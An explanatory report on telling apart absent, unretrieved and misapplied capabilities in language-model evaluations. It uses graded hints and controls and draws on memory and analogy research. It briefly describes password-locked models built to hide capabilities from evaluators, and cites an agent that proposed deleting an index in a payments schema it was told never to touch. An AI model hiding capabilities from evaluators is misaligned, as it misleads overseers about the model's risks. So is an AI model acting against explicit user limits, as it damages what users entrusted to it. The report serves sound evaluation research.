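# Distinguishing absent, unretrieved and misapplied capabilities in model evaluation

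## What can a wrong answer mean?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Large language models are programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on enormous amounts of text, which lets them answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Most evaluations of these models consist of a set of questions and a key of correct answers, and the score is the share the model got right. Developers use such scores to compare models and to judge whether a model has abilities that could do serious harm, for instance in cyberattacks.

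A score measures how often a model fails, but not why. The capability is *absent* if the model lacks the fact, concept or skill that the task needs. It is *unretrieved* if the model has it but doesn't use it on this task under these conditions, and *misapplied* if the model applies the right concept incorrectly. The difference matters most when someone uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. A low score is decent evidence that the model cannot help with a dangerous task if the knowledge behind the task is absent, but if the knowledge is unretrieved, the next user may happen on a wording that brings it out.

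A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a text. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, including the question and any instructions, examples or documents that come with it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), treats the weights as a model's long-term knowledge and the context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, as its working memory. Many current models also generate intermediate text, called their *thinking*, before the final answer. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools, extra computation or training.

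Changing the prompt does not change a model's weights. So if a model reliably fails with one prompt and reliably succeeds with another, it has learned nothing lasting in between, and the difference in results must come from what the prompts contain. This inference does not hold if the model was fine-tuned between the two tests, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

### One question, three models

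The following example is invented and doesn't describe a real test or model. Suppose 1% of a population has a disease. A test for it comes out positive for 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 9% of the people who don't (its false positive rate). A woman from this population tests positive. How likely is it that she has the disease?

Take 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 others, about 89 test positive too. That makes roughly 98 positive results, of which nine belong to people who are ill, so the answer is about 9%. In symbols:

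P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

The rule here is Bayes' theorem. This report calls it the base-rate rule because the answer depends on the base rate, which is how common the disease was before anyone took a test.

Now put the question to three imaginary models, all of which answer "90%".

The rule is absent from Model A, which never learned it. The model treats a 90% sensitivity as if the test were right 90% of the time. Reminding it that the disease is rare doesn't help much. It may lower its answer to 80%, because rare things are less likely, but it has no way to work out how much to lower it. If the evaluator writes the formula into the prompt, Model A may well reach 9%, but this shows only that it can follow a formula it has been given.

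Model B gives the same wrong answer to the plain question. When the prompt also includes the sentence "Take into account how common the disease is", the model sets out the calculation above and gets 9%. The added sentence is a *cue*, which points towards the rule without stating it. The rule was already in the model's weights, but the plain question did not elicit it.

Model C's thinking names Bayes' theorem and notes that the base rate matters. It then swaps two conditional probabilities, treating the 90% as the chance that a person with a positive result is ill, when it is the chance that a person who is ill gets a positive result. A cue would not help here, because the model has already retrieved the rule and misapplied it.

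All three score zero on the question. (A test can also be at fault itself, with a wrong answer key for example, and that is a separate problem.)

### What a system knows and what it does

Psychologists and linguists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. People who know how English phrases fit together also lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses, because they run out of working memory. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

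To decide which kind of failure they are looking at, researchers can remove a possible obstacle and test again. Firestone gives two examples with opposite results. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry, which might suggest they don't know that unsupported objects fall. But babies also have poor motor control, so psychologists devised a test that didn't depend on it. They staged puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, which showed that they did have the knowledge. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak when they grow up around people, but this could be merely because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Because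 the failure remained after the most obvious alternative explanation was removed, Firestone allows that we "might feel safer" in concluding that the competence is absent, which is about as strong as such conclusions get.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word "knowledge", which one might object applies only to people. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while nerves can make a competent student fail. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers worry almost exclusively about performance without competence. But models can also fail at tasks they are competent to do. The same model can fail a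 problem when it has room for only a little thinking and solve it when it has room for more, so failure with little room to think is poor evidence that the competence is missing.

The terms "competence" and "performance" fit Models A and B well enough, but they fit Model C less well. If Model C swaps the probabilities once in fifty attempts, that looks like a slip, similar to saying "swimmed". If it swaps them every time, something seems to be wrong with its competence, even though it can state the rule. This is a reason to keep misapplication as a separate category instead of counting it as a failure of performance.

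"Ideal conditions" are also hard to arrange in practice. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer definitions that an evaluator can work with, though they call their account informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not itself effectively provide the capability. Their example is translating single words from French to English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. Pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. When a prompt exists that would bring the capability out, but a developer or auditor doesn't know which prompt that is, the capability is *hidden* from that party.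 (To study such cases the researchers built some on purpose, training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.)

By these definitions, Model B possesses the base-rate rule but fails to exhibit it on the plain question. Giving Model A the formula is the dictionary case. A prompt containing a worked solution to a similar problem with different numbers falls somewhere in between. It may help the model recall a method it already had, or it may teach the method on the spot, and we can't tell which from the definition.

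### Why absence is hard to prove

Under this definition of possession, an evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but showing that the model lacks it would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all. Greenblatt and colleagues also conclude that a hard-to-find prompt might always exist. Even if no prompt works, the model might still show the ability after some easy fine-tuning. Their definition deliberately excludes such abilities, but they matter a good deal if outsiders can get the weights.

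Even when the prompt stays fixed, a model can answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, because models usually pick their words with some randomness. Suppose a model has failed a problem 128 times out of 128. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^128. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.023 as an upper bound for that prompt only. This is close to 3/128, the rule of thumb that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses to decide when a problem counts as out of a model's reach. At the usual 95% level of confidence, 128 failures are therefore still compatible with a model that solves the problem about once in 43 attempts. A user who can recognise a correct answer could expect to find about 23 in a thousand attempts with such a model.

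So calling a capability "absent" is nearly always a judgement based on how thoroughly people have looked for it. That judgement can be sound, as it probably is for Nim, but its strength depends on which other explanations for the failure the evaluator has ruled out.

### Memories out of reach

The distinction between absent and unretrieved capabilities closely resembles one made in research on human memory. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) distinguished available information, which memory still holds, from accessible information, which a person can retrieve under the conditions of the test. They read lists of words to high-school students and analysed the results of 929 of them. Each list held 12, 24 or 48 words, arranged by category, and the reader announced each category before its words, such as "weapons" before *bomb*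 and *cannon*. Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the others used recall sheets that listed the category names.

The category names improved recall significantly for eight of the nine kinds of list. The largest gain came on the 48-word list with one word per category, where students given the names recalled 19.8 more words on average, an improvement of 126%. All the students had received the same treatment until recall, so the groups must have had the same amount stored. The students without cues had failed to retrieve words that were still in memory, and Tulving and Pearlstone conclude that nobody can infer what is available in memory from what is accessible.

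Tulving and Pearlstone found that guessing explained little of the gain, although a student who reads "weapons" could guess *bomb* without remembering it. They took the list with the smallest significant gain, on which the cued students had each written down 3.1 more words than the others. Using norms for which words people produce when they hear a category name, they estimated that guessing would account for 0.16 correct words among those extra responses. The actual difference was 1.7 correct words. The category names also increased the number of categories from which students remembered anything, while the number of words per remembered category stayed at 2.32 with or without them. The names helped students reach a category in memory but not recall more words from it, which is roughly what the reminder about the base rate does for Model B.

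Access also varies when the cue stays the same. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving tested people's recall of one list three times in a row. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests, so a single failure to recall a word was weak evidence that the person had lost it.

### Strategies that children don't use, or don't benefit from

A distinction from research on children's memory also covers misapplication. In the 1960s the psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues asked children aged five to ten to memorise a sequence of pictures. Older children remembered more and were more likely to rehearse, that is, to repeat the names to themselves. Pressley and Harris (2008) recount in *Cognitive Strategies Instruction* that a follow-up study taught rehearsal to young children who did not rehearse on their own. They learned it easily, and their recall improved.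 Flavell called their original failure a *production deficiency*, meaning that the child doesn't produce the strategy spontaneously but can use it and benefit from it after instruction. He contrasted it with a *mediational deficiency*, which Brown and DeLoache (1977) define in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* as producing the strategy, spontaneously or under instruction, without benefiting from it.

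Patricia Miller later added the *utilization deficiency*, in which a child uses a suitable strategy spontaneously but gains little or nothing from it. Bjorklund, Schneider and colleagues (1994), in *Training and Extension of a Memory Strategy*, observed the pattern in nine- and ten-year-olds. They taught some of the children to sort 18 pictures into categories before memorising them. The trained children's average recall rose from 9.6 pictures to 12.1 during training. A week later, with new pictures and no reminder, they still sorted by category, but their recall had fallen back to 9.6. In the studies reported in *What causes a memory strategy utilization deficiency?*, Miller, Seier and colleagues (1994) traced part of the problem to children's failure to relate the task to what they already knew about such situations.

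Mediation deficiency roughly corresponds to Model A, production deficiency to Model B, and utilization deficiency to Model C. The match is useful but inexact in several places.

Psychologists don't use the word "mediation" consistently. Pressley and Harris describe a child who cannot carry out the strategy even when asked, and Lumen Learning's textbook describes one who doesn't understand it. Both resemble Model A. Brown and DeLoache's definition describes a child who produces the strategy but isn't helped by it, which sounds much more like Model C. Waters (2000) argued in *Memory Strategy Development* that the newer idea of a utilization deficiency added to the confusion by obscuring the older contrast between mediation and production.

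A child with a utilization deficiency may sort the pictures perfectly well and still remember no more of them, perhaps because sorting uses up the attention that memorising needs. This isn't quite misapplication either, because Model C makes an identifiable mistake and the child does not.

The production deficiency raises a more serious problem, because the experimenters taught the children to rehearse. A child who succeeds after the lesson may have already had the strategy and not thought of it, or she may have learned it in the lesson. The difference may not matter much to developmental psychologists, who mainly wanted to know whether rehearsal causes better memory, but it is the central question for an evaluator, as in the French dictionary example. Brown and DeLoache make the related complaint that this line of research describes the youngest children by what they don't do, without showing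 what they know.

Tulving and Pearlstone knew which words their participants had heard, because they had read them out a few minutes earlier. Evaluators of language models rarely have this advantage, and often can't tell whether a given fact was in the training text, let alone whether the model retained it.

### Relative to a task, and a matter of degree

Each of the three labels describes a model's performance on a particular task, with a particular prompt and amount of thinking. Model B fails to retrieve the base-rate rule for a medical question in plain words, but it might use the rule unprompted on a question headed "Bayes' theorem, exercise 4". Miller (2000) moved in a similar direction in *How Best to Utilize a Deficiency*, her reply to Waters, by considering children's deficiencies in light of how much support a situation gives and how specific to situations their skills are.

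Whether a model shows a capability can depend on the language of the question. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests knowledge about particular regions both in English and in the original language of the question. A model answers some items correctly in only one of the two languages, which suggests that it has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it in the other. On other items, the 23 models taken together do no better than chance in either language, and *INCLUDE-2.0* treats absence as the most plausible explanation. That evidence is limited to those models and the two languages in which each item was tested. Results can also depend on the *harness*, the software around a model that handles its tools, memory and context. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a capacity absent in the bare model may appear once a harness is added. Anyone who calls a capability absent should therefore say whether they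 mean the model or the whole system.

A model can also partly understand a concept. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) asks a model the same question repeatedly and grades its knowledge by the share of correct answers. The grade is "missing" at 20% or less, "confused" between 20% and 80%, and "mastered" above that. These cut-offs are conventions, and the lower one makes it easy to claim that knowledge is absent. A model that gave the correct answer to the disease question, 9%, in one attempt out of ten would be graded "missing", though it seems unlikely to keep reaching that number by luck.

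A model may also know only some of the facts behind a failed answer. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) examined cases where models had failed to apply knowledge, and tested the associated facts separately. In 29.1% of the cases the models could neither recall nor recognise those facts, and in 13.3% they recalled all of them. The remaining 57.6% fell in between. The label "application failure" therefore covered some cases that look like Model A, some that look like Model C, and a majority that look like neither. Where models had failed to recall a fact, they still answered a recognition question about it correctly 37.8% of the time. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, and recognition is easier than recall anyway because, as Tulving and Pearlstone warned, a recognition test supplies the item that recall requires a person to produce.

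Sorting errors by reading them runs into the same overlap. *KLEAR* (2026) used a language model to classify 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models by type of failure, and 867 of them received more than one type. Two of the models then retried a subset of the questions with the necessary knowledge in the prompt. This corrected knowledge errors more often than application errors, but it still corrected most of the application errors. The classifier may have mislabelled them, or a rule may be easier to apply correctly when it is in the prompt than when the model has to recall it. *KLEAR* treats the result as supporting evidence and not as a definitive explanation of any single error, which seems right.

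## How does giving a model help in steps separate the three failures?

Models A, B and C give the same wrong answer to the disease question, but they respond differently to help. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of model she has can therefore offer help in steps, starting with very little, and note the step at which the answers become correct.

### Three factors behind one score

To solve a task by means of a concept, a model must have the concept, retrieve it and apply it correctly. It may also reach the right answer some other way. So:

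P(success) = P(available) × P(retrieved given available) × P(applied correctly given retrieved) + P(success by other routes)

As Tulving and Pearlstone used the term, information is "available" if memory holds it, whether or not anything retrieves it. An absent concept lowers the first factor, an unretrieved concept the second, and a misapplied concept the third.

If we ignore the other routes, we can write a model's three factors in brackets, in the order of the formula. A model at (0.4, 1, 1) has the concept for 40% of the items and uses it correctly on all of them. A model at (1, 0.4, 1) has every concept but retrieves the right one only 40% of the time. A model at (1, 1, 0.4) always retrieves the right concept but misapplies it on 60% of the items. All three score 40%, and a model at (0.74, 0.74, 0.74) scores about the same, so we can't tell from the score which factor is low, or even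 whether the model has one large weakness or three moderate ones.

A model can also reach the right answer by guessing, by remembering it from the training text, or by using a different method from the one the examiner had in mind. These routes can raise its score a lot. On questions with four options, a model that uses the concept to answer 40% of the items correctly and guesses blindly on the rest scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% on average.

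One score can't determine three unknown factors, so the evaluator needs more measurements. Testing the model with different kinds of help can provide them, as long as each kind affects one factor and leaves the others roughly unchanged.

### A ladder of four conditions

The evaluator gives the model every item under four conditions, each in a new conversation so that no help carries over. The first prompt is the bare question, and the second adds an instruction to look for a relevant concept, such as "Before you answer, consider whether a general principle applies". The third prompt names the concept ("Bayes' theorem"), and the fourth states its content, here the formula and what its symbols stand for. The instruction and the name are cues, while the formula is supplied knowledge, like the French–English dictionary in the definition of a reasonable prompt.

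Suppose a test has 200 items, each built around one concept, and a model produces these (invented) results:

| Condition | Correct out of 200 | Gain | What the gain suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 80 | – | – |
| Told to look for a relevant concept | 90 | 10 | The model could find the concept but hadn't made the effort to look |
| Told the concept's name | 130 | 40 | The model had the concept, but its own search didn't turn it up |
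| Given the concept's content | 150 | 20 | The content was missing from the weights, or too patchy to use |

The instruction to look for a concept doesn't point to any particular one, so the model needed only effort to solve the ten extra items. The concept's name identifies one but contains no formula, so any formula the model used on the next 40 items must have come from its weights. For the 20 items it solved only when given the content, the most likely explanation is that it had nothing usable under that name.

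The results also give rough values for the three factors if we assume that naming a concept always leads the model to retrieve it if the model has it, that stating the content makes it both available and retrieved, and that the other routes are negligible. When the content is stated, the share of correct answers equals the application factor, 150/200 = 0.75. When only the concept is named, the share equals availability times application, 130/200 = 0.65, so availability is 0.65/0.75 ≈ 0.87. Without help, the share is the product of all three factors, 0.40, so retrieval is 0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.62. On these numbers, retrieval is the model's weakest factor and availability is its strongest.

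These values depend on the assumptions, the weakest of which is probably that a model applies a rule equally well whether the rule is in its weights or in the prompt. The *KLEAR* results already gave some reason to doubt this. If the application factor were 0.70 with the name alone and 0.75 with the content, availability would be 0.65/0.70 ≈ 0.93, and the estimated share of absent concepts would fall from 13% to 7% on the same data. The retrieval estimate would stay at 0.62 because it doesn't depend on the last condition.

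Fifty items remain wrong even with the content in the prompt. Misapplication is only one possible cause. An item may need a second concept that the help didn't mention. The model may have misread the question, made an arithmetic error or given the answer in a form the marking program rejected. The statement of the rule may have been too terse to use, or the answer key may be wrong. To count an item as misapplied, the evaluator has to find the right concept in the model's working and point to the wrong use of it, preferably the same wrong use on several attempts. (Items in studies of models that can state a concept but not apply it are built for this purpose.) The evaluator can also add further steps of help, such as a calculator, a clearer statement of the rule or the second concept, and see how many of the fifty the model still gets wrong.

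### The general and the doctor

The design comes from experiments on analogy in people. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that a doctor can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so they add up only where they meet.

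Before seeing this problem, some of the students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. Across the 1980 experiments and a 1983 follow-up paper, about 10% of people solved the radiation problem without the story, about 30% after reading it, and about 80% had solved it once the experimenter told them the story might help.

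The fourth experiment of the 1980 paper gives the cleanest comparison. Twenty-seven undergraduates memorised three stories of similar length, only one of which, the general's, was relevant to the radiation problem. Twelve of them then read the problem with a sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which story or how it was connected. Eleven of the twelve found the solution. Of the fifteen who read the problem without that sentence, three solved it, two of them only partly. Those two reported that they hadn't thought of using the stories, and seem to have succeeded without them.

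Gick and Holyoak could rule out poor memory as the reason for the gap, because they had assigned people to the two groups at random and both groups had recalled about the same amount of the general's story (32 and 34 of its 43 component statements). The students without the hint remembered most of the story but didn't notice its connection to tumours.

In the fifth experiment, each person tried the problem both before and after the hint. Of 37 people who read the general's story, 43% found the solution without the hint and 76% had found it by the end. People might do better on a second attempt anyway, so another ten went through the same steps with an irrelevant story. One of them solved the problem before reading anything, and none of the rest solved it later, even when told to use the story. The group was small, but the result makes it unlikely that the gain after the hint came from a break,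 a second try or encouragement. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later repeated the 1980 design and found that, without the hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who hadn't.

Two later findings complicate the idea that a hint acts on retrieval alone. In one experiment in Gick and Holyoak's *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), people saw only a pair of diagrams, one with a single large arrow and the other with several small arrows converging on a point. About 10% solved the radiation problem before the hint, no more than without any preparation, but about 70% had solved it after the hint. So people can be almost unable to retrieve knowledge unprompted and still be able to use it. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount a second finding, that among people who had read two analogous stories and described what they had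 in common, those who described the shared solution more fully were more likely to solve the new problem both before and after the hint. If the hint had only triggered retrieval, how well people had understood the stories should have mattered less afterwards. Availability seems to come in degrees, and a cue seems to work better on well-organised knowledge. The 20 items on the ladder that needed the content may therefore include concepts that the model had learned only vaguely.

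Novick and Holyoak (1991) divide application into mapping, which means working out what in the old problem corresponds to what in the new one, and adaptation, which means changing the old solution to fit. Someone can see that the army corresponds to the rays and still get stuck on adaptation, because a general can divide an army by giving an order, but a doctor may need several ray machines.

The hint in these experiments was also stronger than its wording suggests, because the students had just read three stories at most and could try each in turn. Gick and Holyoak point out that this would be hopeless in everyday life, where almost anything in memory might be relevant. A language model told to "look for a relevant concept" has the same problem, so the instruction is a much weaker cue than the students received, and a small gain from it is little evidence of how much the model has stored.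 Models are easier to test in another respect, because every new conversation starts from the same weights, whereas the fifth experiment needed an extra group because people remember a hint once they have seen it.

### Rules that no model could have learned

Gick and Holyoak knew that their students had the story. Researchers can also set a task whose rules the model certainly hasn't learned, to see how a model fails when it lacks a capability. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* with fifteen office tasks, such as auditing airline bookings or scoring the risk in contract clauses, using synthetic records. An agent, a model that works in steps by opening files and running commands, had to produce a result that a program could check exactly.

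Each task depended on a few kilobytes of text containing private rules, reference tables and small utility programs. In one task, the agent calculates a product's cost from its parts list. The private rules add 12% overhead at every level of assembly, count a part with no listed price as 0.00, and assign −1.00 to a part that contains itself. A sensible accountant could choose other values for all of these, so an agent without the rules may do competent work and still get the wrong answer.

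The researchers ran every task with and without the rules, using identical instructions. The instructions mentioned only an "established in-house specification" and told the agent to follow common conventions if it found none, so that an agent without the rules would still submit an answer. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code harness, made five attempts at each task in each condition. It passed 0 of 75 attempts without the rules and 51 of 75 with them. With the rules, it passed all five attempts on eight tasks and failed all five on three.

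Tian and colleagues tested whether any official-looking document would have helped by making the agent work more carefully. They wrote a false version of the rules for the parts-list task, almost the same in length and structure, with 15% overhead and two other plausible but wrong values. Opus failed all five attempts with the false rules and passed all five with the true ones, which rules out the mere presence of a document as the explanation on that task. The control is less demanding than it would be for public knowledge, though, because a model that follows the false rules is bound to fail and a model that ignores them has no way to look up the true ones. If the document misstated a textbook theorem instead, a model that noticed the error could fall back on what it had learned.

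A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, running in a different harness called OpenCode, passed only 17 of 75 attempts with the rules available. It failed all five attempts at the parts-list task and all five at the contract task. On the ladder, these would be failures with the content supplied, which an evaluator could too quickly classify as misapplication. Tian and colleagues then retested the model on both tasks in an ordinary conversation, without the harness. The model first had to restate the private rules from the supplied text. It then received the task and the data in the conversation, with no files to find and no tools to use. In 20 conversations, ten per task, Qwen restated every rule correctly and got every answer right.

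Qwen could therefore understand the rules and do the calculation. In the harness, it probably failed at finding files, handling tools or writing the output in the required format. The comparison doesn't isolate one of these, and it changed other things too: the contract task used a subset of the contracts, and restating the rules first may have reminded Qwen to use them. But it does show that a model can get some of the items at the top of the ladder right, like the last fifty in the worked example, without any new knowledge.

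The researchers describe the jump from 0 to 51 as evidence, but not proof, that access to the rules made the difference, and they don't claim to have separated knowledge from capability. With five attempts per condition, a task with no passes could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. Automatic checks for leaked rules covered nine of the fifteen tasks, and they search for stated values, so they could miss a paraphrase. The two models ran in different harnesses, so Qwen's lower total reflects the whole system, not the model alone. The probe in plain conversation covered one model and two tasks. Some of the supplied texts also included ready-made programs for difficult algorithms, which saved the agent work as well as giving it information, so on those tasks the text may have made up for missing skill as well as missing knowledge.

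The size of the jump also depends on the rules being private, and gains are smaller when a model may already have some of the knowledge. Tian and colleagues cite a customer-service test for a telephone company, in which GPT-4.1 scored 34.2% and o4-mini 42.1% without help. With a manual of procedures in the prompt, they scored 51.8% and 59.4%. Of the tasks each model had never solved without the manual, GPT-4.1 solved 53% with it and o4-mini solved 57%. These results are hard to interpret without also testing the models with less help, because the manual may have taught them the procedures or reminded them of what any telephone company does.

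### Three ways for help to mislead the evaluator

Help can give away the solution. If a question asks which principle explains a phenomenon, naming the principle gives the answer. On a multiple-choice item, the name may reveal the answer by ruling out the other three options. A worked example can leak even more, because the model may copy its steps and change only the numbers. The evaluator can test for leaks by giving the model the help and the answer options without the question. If the model picks the right option more often than chance, the help contains too much. It's also worth cutting the help down to the rule itself. On one task, Tian and colleagues cut the text from 4,379 bytes to 1,078 by removing the explanations and worked examples, and Opus still passed all five attempts.

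A name can also help in a way that has little to do with the concept. "Use Bayes' theorem" tells the model that the question is about probability, that it is harder than it looks, and that somebody expects a calculation. The control is to supply wrong names, such as "the central limit theorem", taken from the same field and equally well known. Suppose that wrong names bring the 200-item model from 80 correct to 95. Right names brought it to 130, so 15 of the 50 extra items could be due to having been given any name at all, and about 35 to having been given the right one. (An even smaller cue than a name is the first token of the answer, and it needs the same kind of control.)

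Naming the wrong theorem can also mislead a model. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested models on olympiad-level inequalities and counted a solution as correct only if both the final answer and the reasoning were sound. On 40 of the problems, they added the most frequent theorems in their training problems as hints. Given one or two of these theorems, Grok 3 mini, o3-mini and o4-mini became less accurate, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved. The theorems were true, but the researchers had chosen them by frequency and not by whether they suited the problem. When they supplied suitable theorems, o3-mini's accuracy rose by up to 11%. An evaluator who had tried only the frequent theorems might have concluded that o3-mini couldn't use theorems at all.

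Help can also steer people towards one solution and away from others. In the second experiment of the 1980 paper, students who had the general's story to work from proposed an average of 1.17 solutions of other kinds, compared with 2.12 in the group without a story. Only 2% of them suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of the group without a story. In terms of the formula, help can raise the retrieval factor while lowering the success by other routes, and the total score shows only the net effect.

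This distorts the comparison between right and wrong names. If wrong names had dragged the model down to 60 correct answers, the difference between the two conditions would be 70 items, but 20 of those would reflect the model following bad advice. Both conditions therefore need to be compared with the bare question and with a third control, irrelevant text of the same length as the help. A longer prompt can distract a model or change its answers arbitrarily, and the irrelevant text shows how large that effect is. The story that the ten extra people read in the fifth experiment of 1980 was the same kind of control.

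The last problem is that some items go from right to wrong when the model is given help. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) took competition mathematics problems and gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, longer and longer opening pieces of a solution written by its sister model, which reasons at length. On just 25–32% of the problems, once the small model had enough of the solution to succeed, it kept succeeding as the pieces got longer. On the others, it would succeed with a shorter piece and fail again with a longer one. These partial solutions are much stronger hints than anything on the ladder, so the exact figures don't apply there. Fan and colleagues think the extra material can distract the model, although some of the reversals may be chance.

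An evaluator scoring the ladder of hints also has to account for chance. Fan and colleagues record the shortest hint that leads to a correct answer. That works for generating training data, but as a diagnosis it would tend to overrate the model by counting lucky answers. If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly at each of 25 hint lengths, regardless of the hint, it will succeed at least once 72% of the time. The evaluator should therefore give each condition the same number of attempts and compare the success rates.

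She should also track each item separately. In the worked example, the score rose from 80 to 90 when the model was told to look for a concept. The model could have gained ten items and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 15. If the instruction made no difference and each changed item were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as ten to none would occur about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. The first result would therefore be good evidence that some items needed only effort, but the second would be hardly any evidence of that. She can also run the bare questions twice to see how many items change when the prompt stays the same.

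### Sorting errors without changing anything

All this takes a lot of runs. It takes far fewer to sort the failures by type, either by choosing items that should allow only one kind of failure or by reading what the model wrote.

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates types of failure by the choice of test items. Its 9,448 items fall into four groups, one for each type. In a *knowledge missing* failure, the model's weights lack the information. In a *knowledge error*, they hold false or outdated information. In a *reasoning error*, the model has the facts but combines them wrongly. In an *instruction-following error*, it has the knowledge and the reasoning but breaks an explicit constraint, such as a length limit. The items for missing knowledge include recent news, invented entities and private information. The reasoning questions are supposed to contain all the premises. The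 24 models tested ranked differently on the four groups, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.68, so the groups seem to measure partly different things.

But the researchers assigned a diagnosis to each item before any model had answered it, so a wrong answer counts as missing knowledge whenever the item is in that group. Some of these items come from SciQ, a collection of school science questions, and a large model's training data very probably included most of those facts. There is no group for knowledge that a model has but doesn't retrieve, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the missing-knowledge group may be of this sort. The reasoning group has the reverse problem, because it includes mathematical olympiad problems, which state their premises but not the theorems needed to solve them. A model could fail these because it doesn't know a theorem. On the ladder, giving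 the model the name and the content in separate steps would distinguish these cases.

*PRISM* tests one intervention that bears on the categories, comparing Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples. After fine-tuning, the error rate on mathematical reasoning fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but knowledge errors rose from 43.2% to 67.0% and instruction-following errors from 35.3% to 61.9%. Fine-tuning on reasoning changed the other two categories much more than reasoning itself, so the category of an error is a poor guide to what will fix it.

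In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead studied transcripts. They collected more than 3,100 from agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models using websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model read the failed attempts and assigned each one or more causes from a list of seven, including planning errors, false assumptions and "catastrophic forgetting", in which the agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context. On 40 transcripts, two human experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model reached 0.84 with one of the experts.

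These figures are respectable, but they measure whether readers give a transcript the same label, and two readers with the same mistaken theory would agree perfectly. The text a model produces while it works may also not reflect how it reached its answer, as Wu and colleagues point out about step-by-step explanations. Wang and colleagues did intervene on task length by adding required steps, and success dropped sharply beyond a certain length. That experiment shows where agents fail, but the explanation of why they fail depends on the labels.

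One of their own examples shows what a further intervention could add. A user tells a database agent never to touch the payments schema, the part of the database that holds payments. Much later, while tidying up, the agent proposes deleting an index on the payments tables. They label this catastrophic forgetting, because the instruction was still in the context and the agent apparently overlooked it. But the transcript is equally consistent with the agent keeping the instruction in mind and not thinking that an index counts as part of the schema.

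To tell these apart, an evaluator can copy the transcript up to the step before the mistake and let the agent continue from there, say 20 times with the transcript unchanged, 20 times with the instruction repeated, and 20 times with an unrelated sentence of the same length. If repeating the instruction stops the deletions and the unrelated sentence doesn't, the agent had failed to retrieve the instruction. If the deletions continue until the evaluator also adds that indexes belong to the schema, the agent had misinterpreted the instruction. Doing this for all 3,100 transcripts would be impractical, but testing a few dozen from each category would show how often the label predicts which kind of help works.

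## When does the fault lie with the test?

All of these experiments attribute wrong answers to the model, but the test can also be at fault. It may mark a good answer wrong, include a task that nobody could solve, or require a skill besides the one the evaluator wants to measure. In those cases, the evaluator is wrong to call the capability absent, unretrieved or misapplied, however carefully she helped the model.

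Faulty items also affect some of the three diagnoses more than others. Suppose 20 of the 50 items that the model still got wrong at the top of the ladder have a wrong answer key and were therefore counted as misapplication. Leaving them out raises the application factor from 0.75 to 150/180 ≈ 0.83. Availability and retrieval stay the same, because each is a ratio between two conditions and the bad items lower the scores in both by the same proportion. An ambiguous question distorts the retrieval factor instead, since naming the concept may just clarify what the question meant.

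### What else a test requires

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability. They distinguish three factors that can make a competent model fail.

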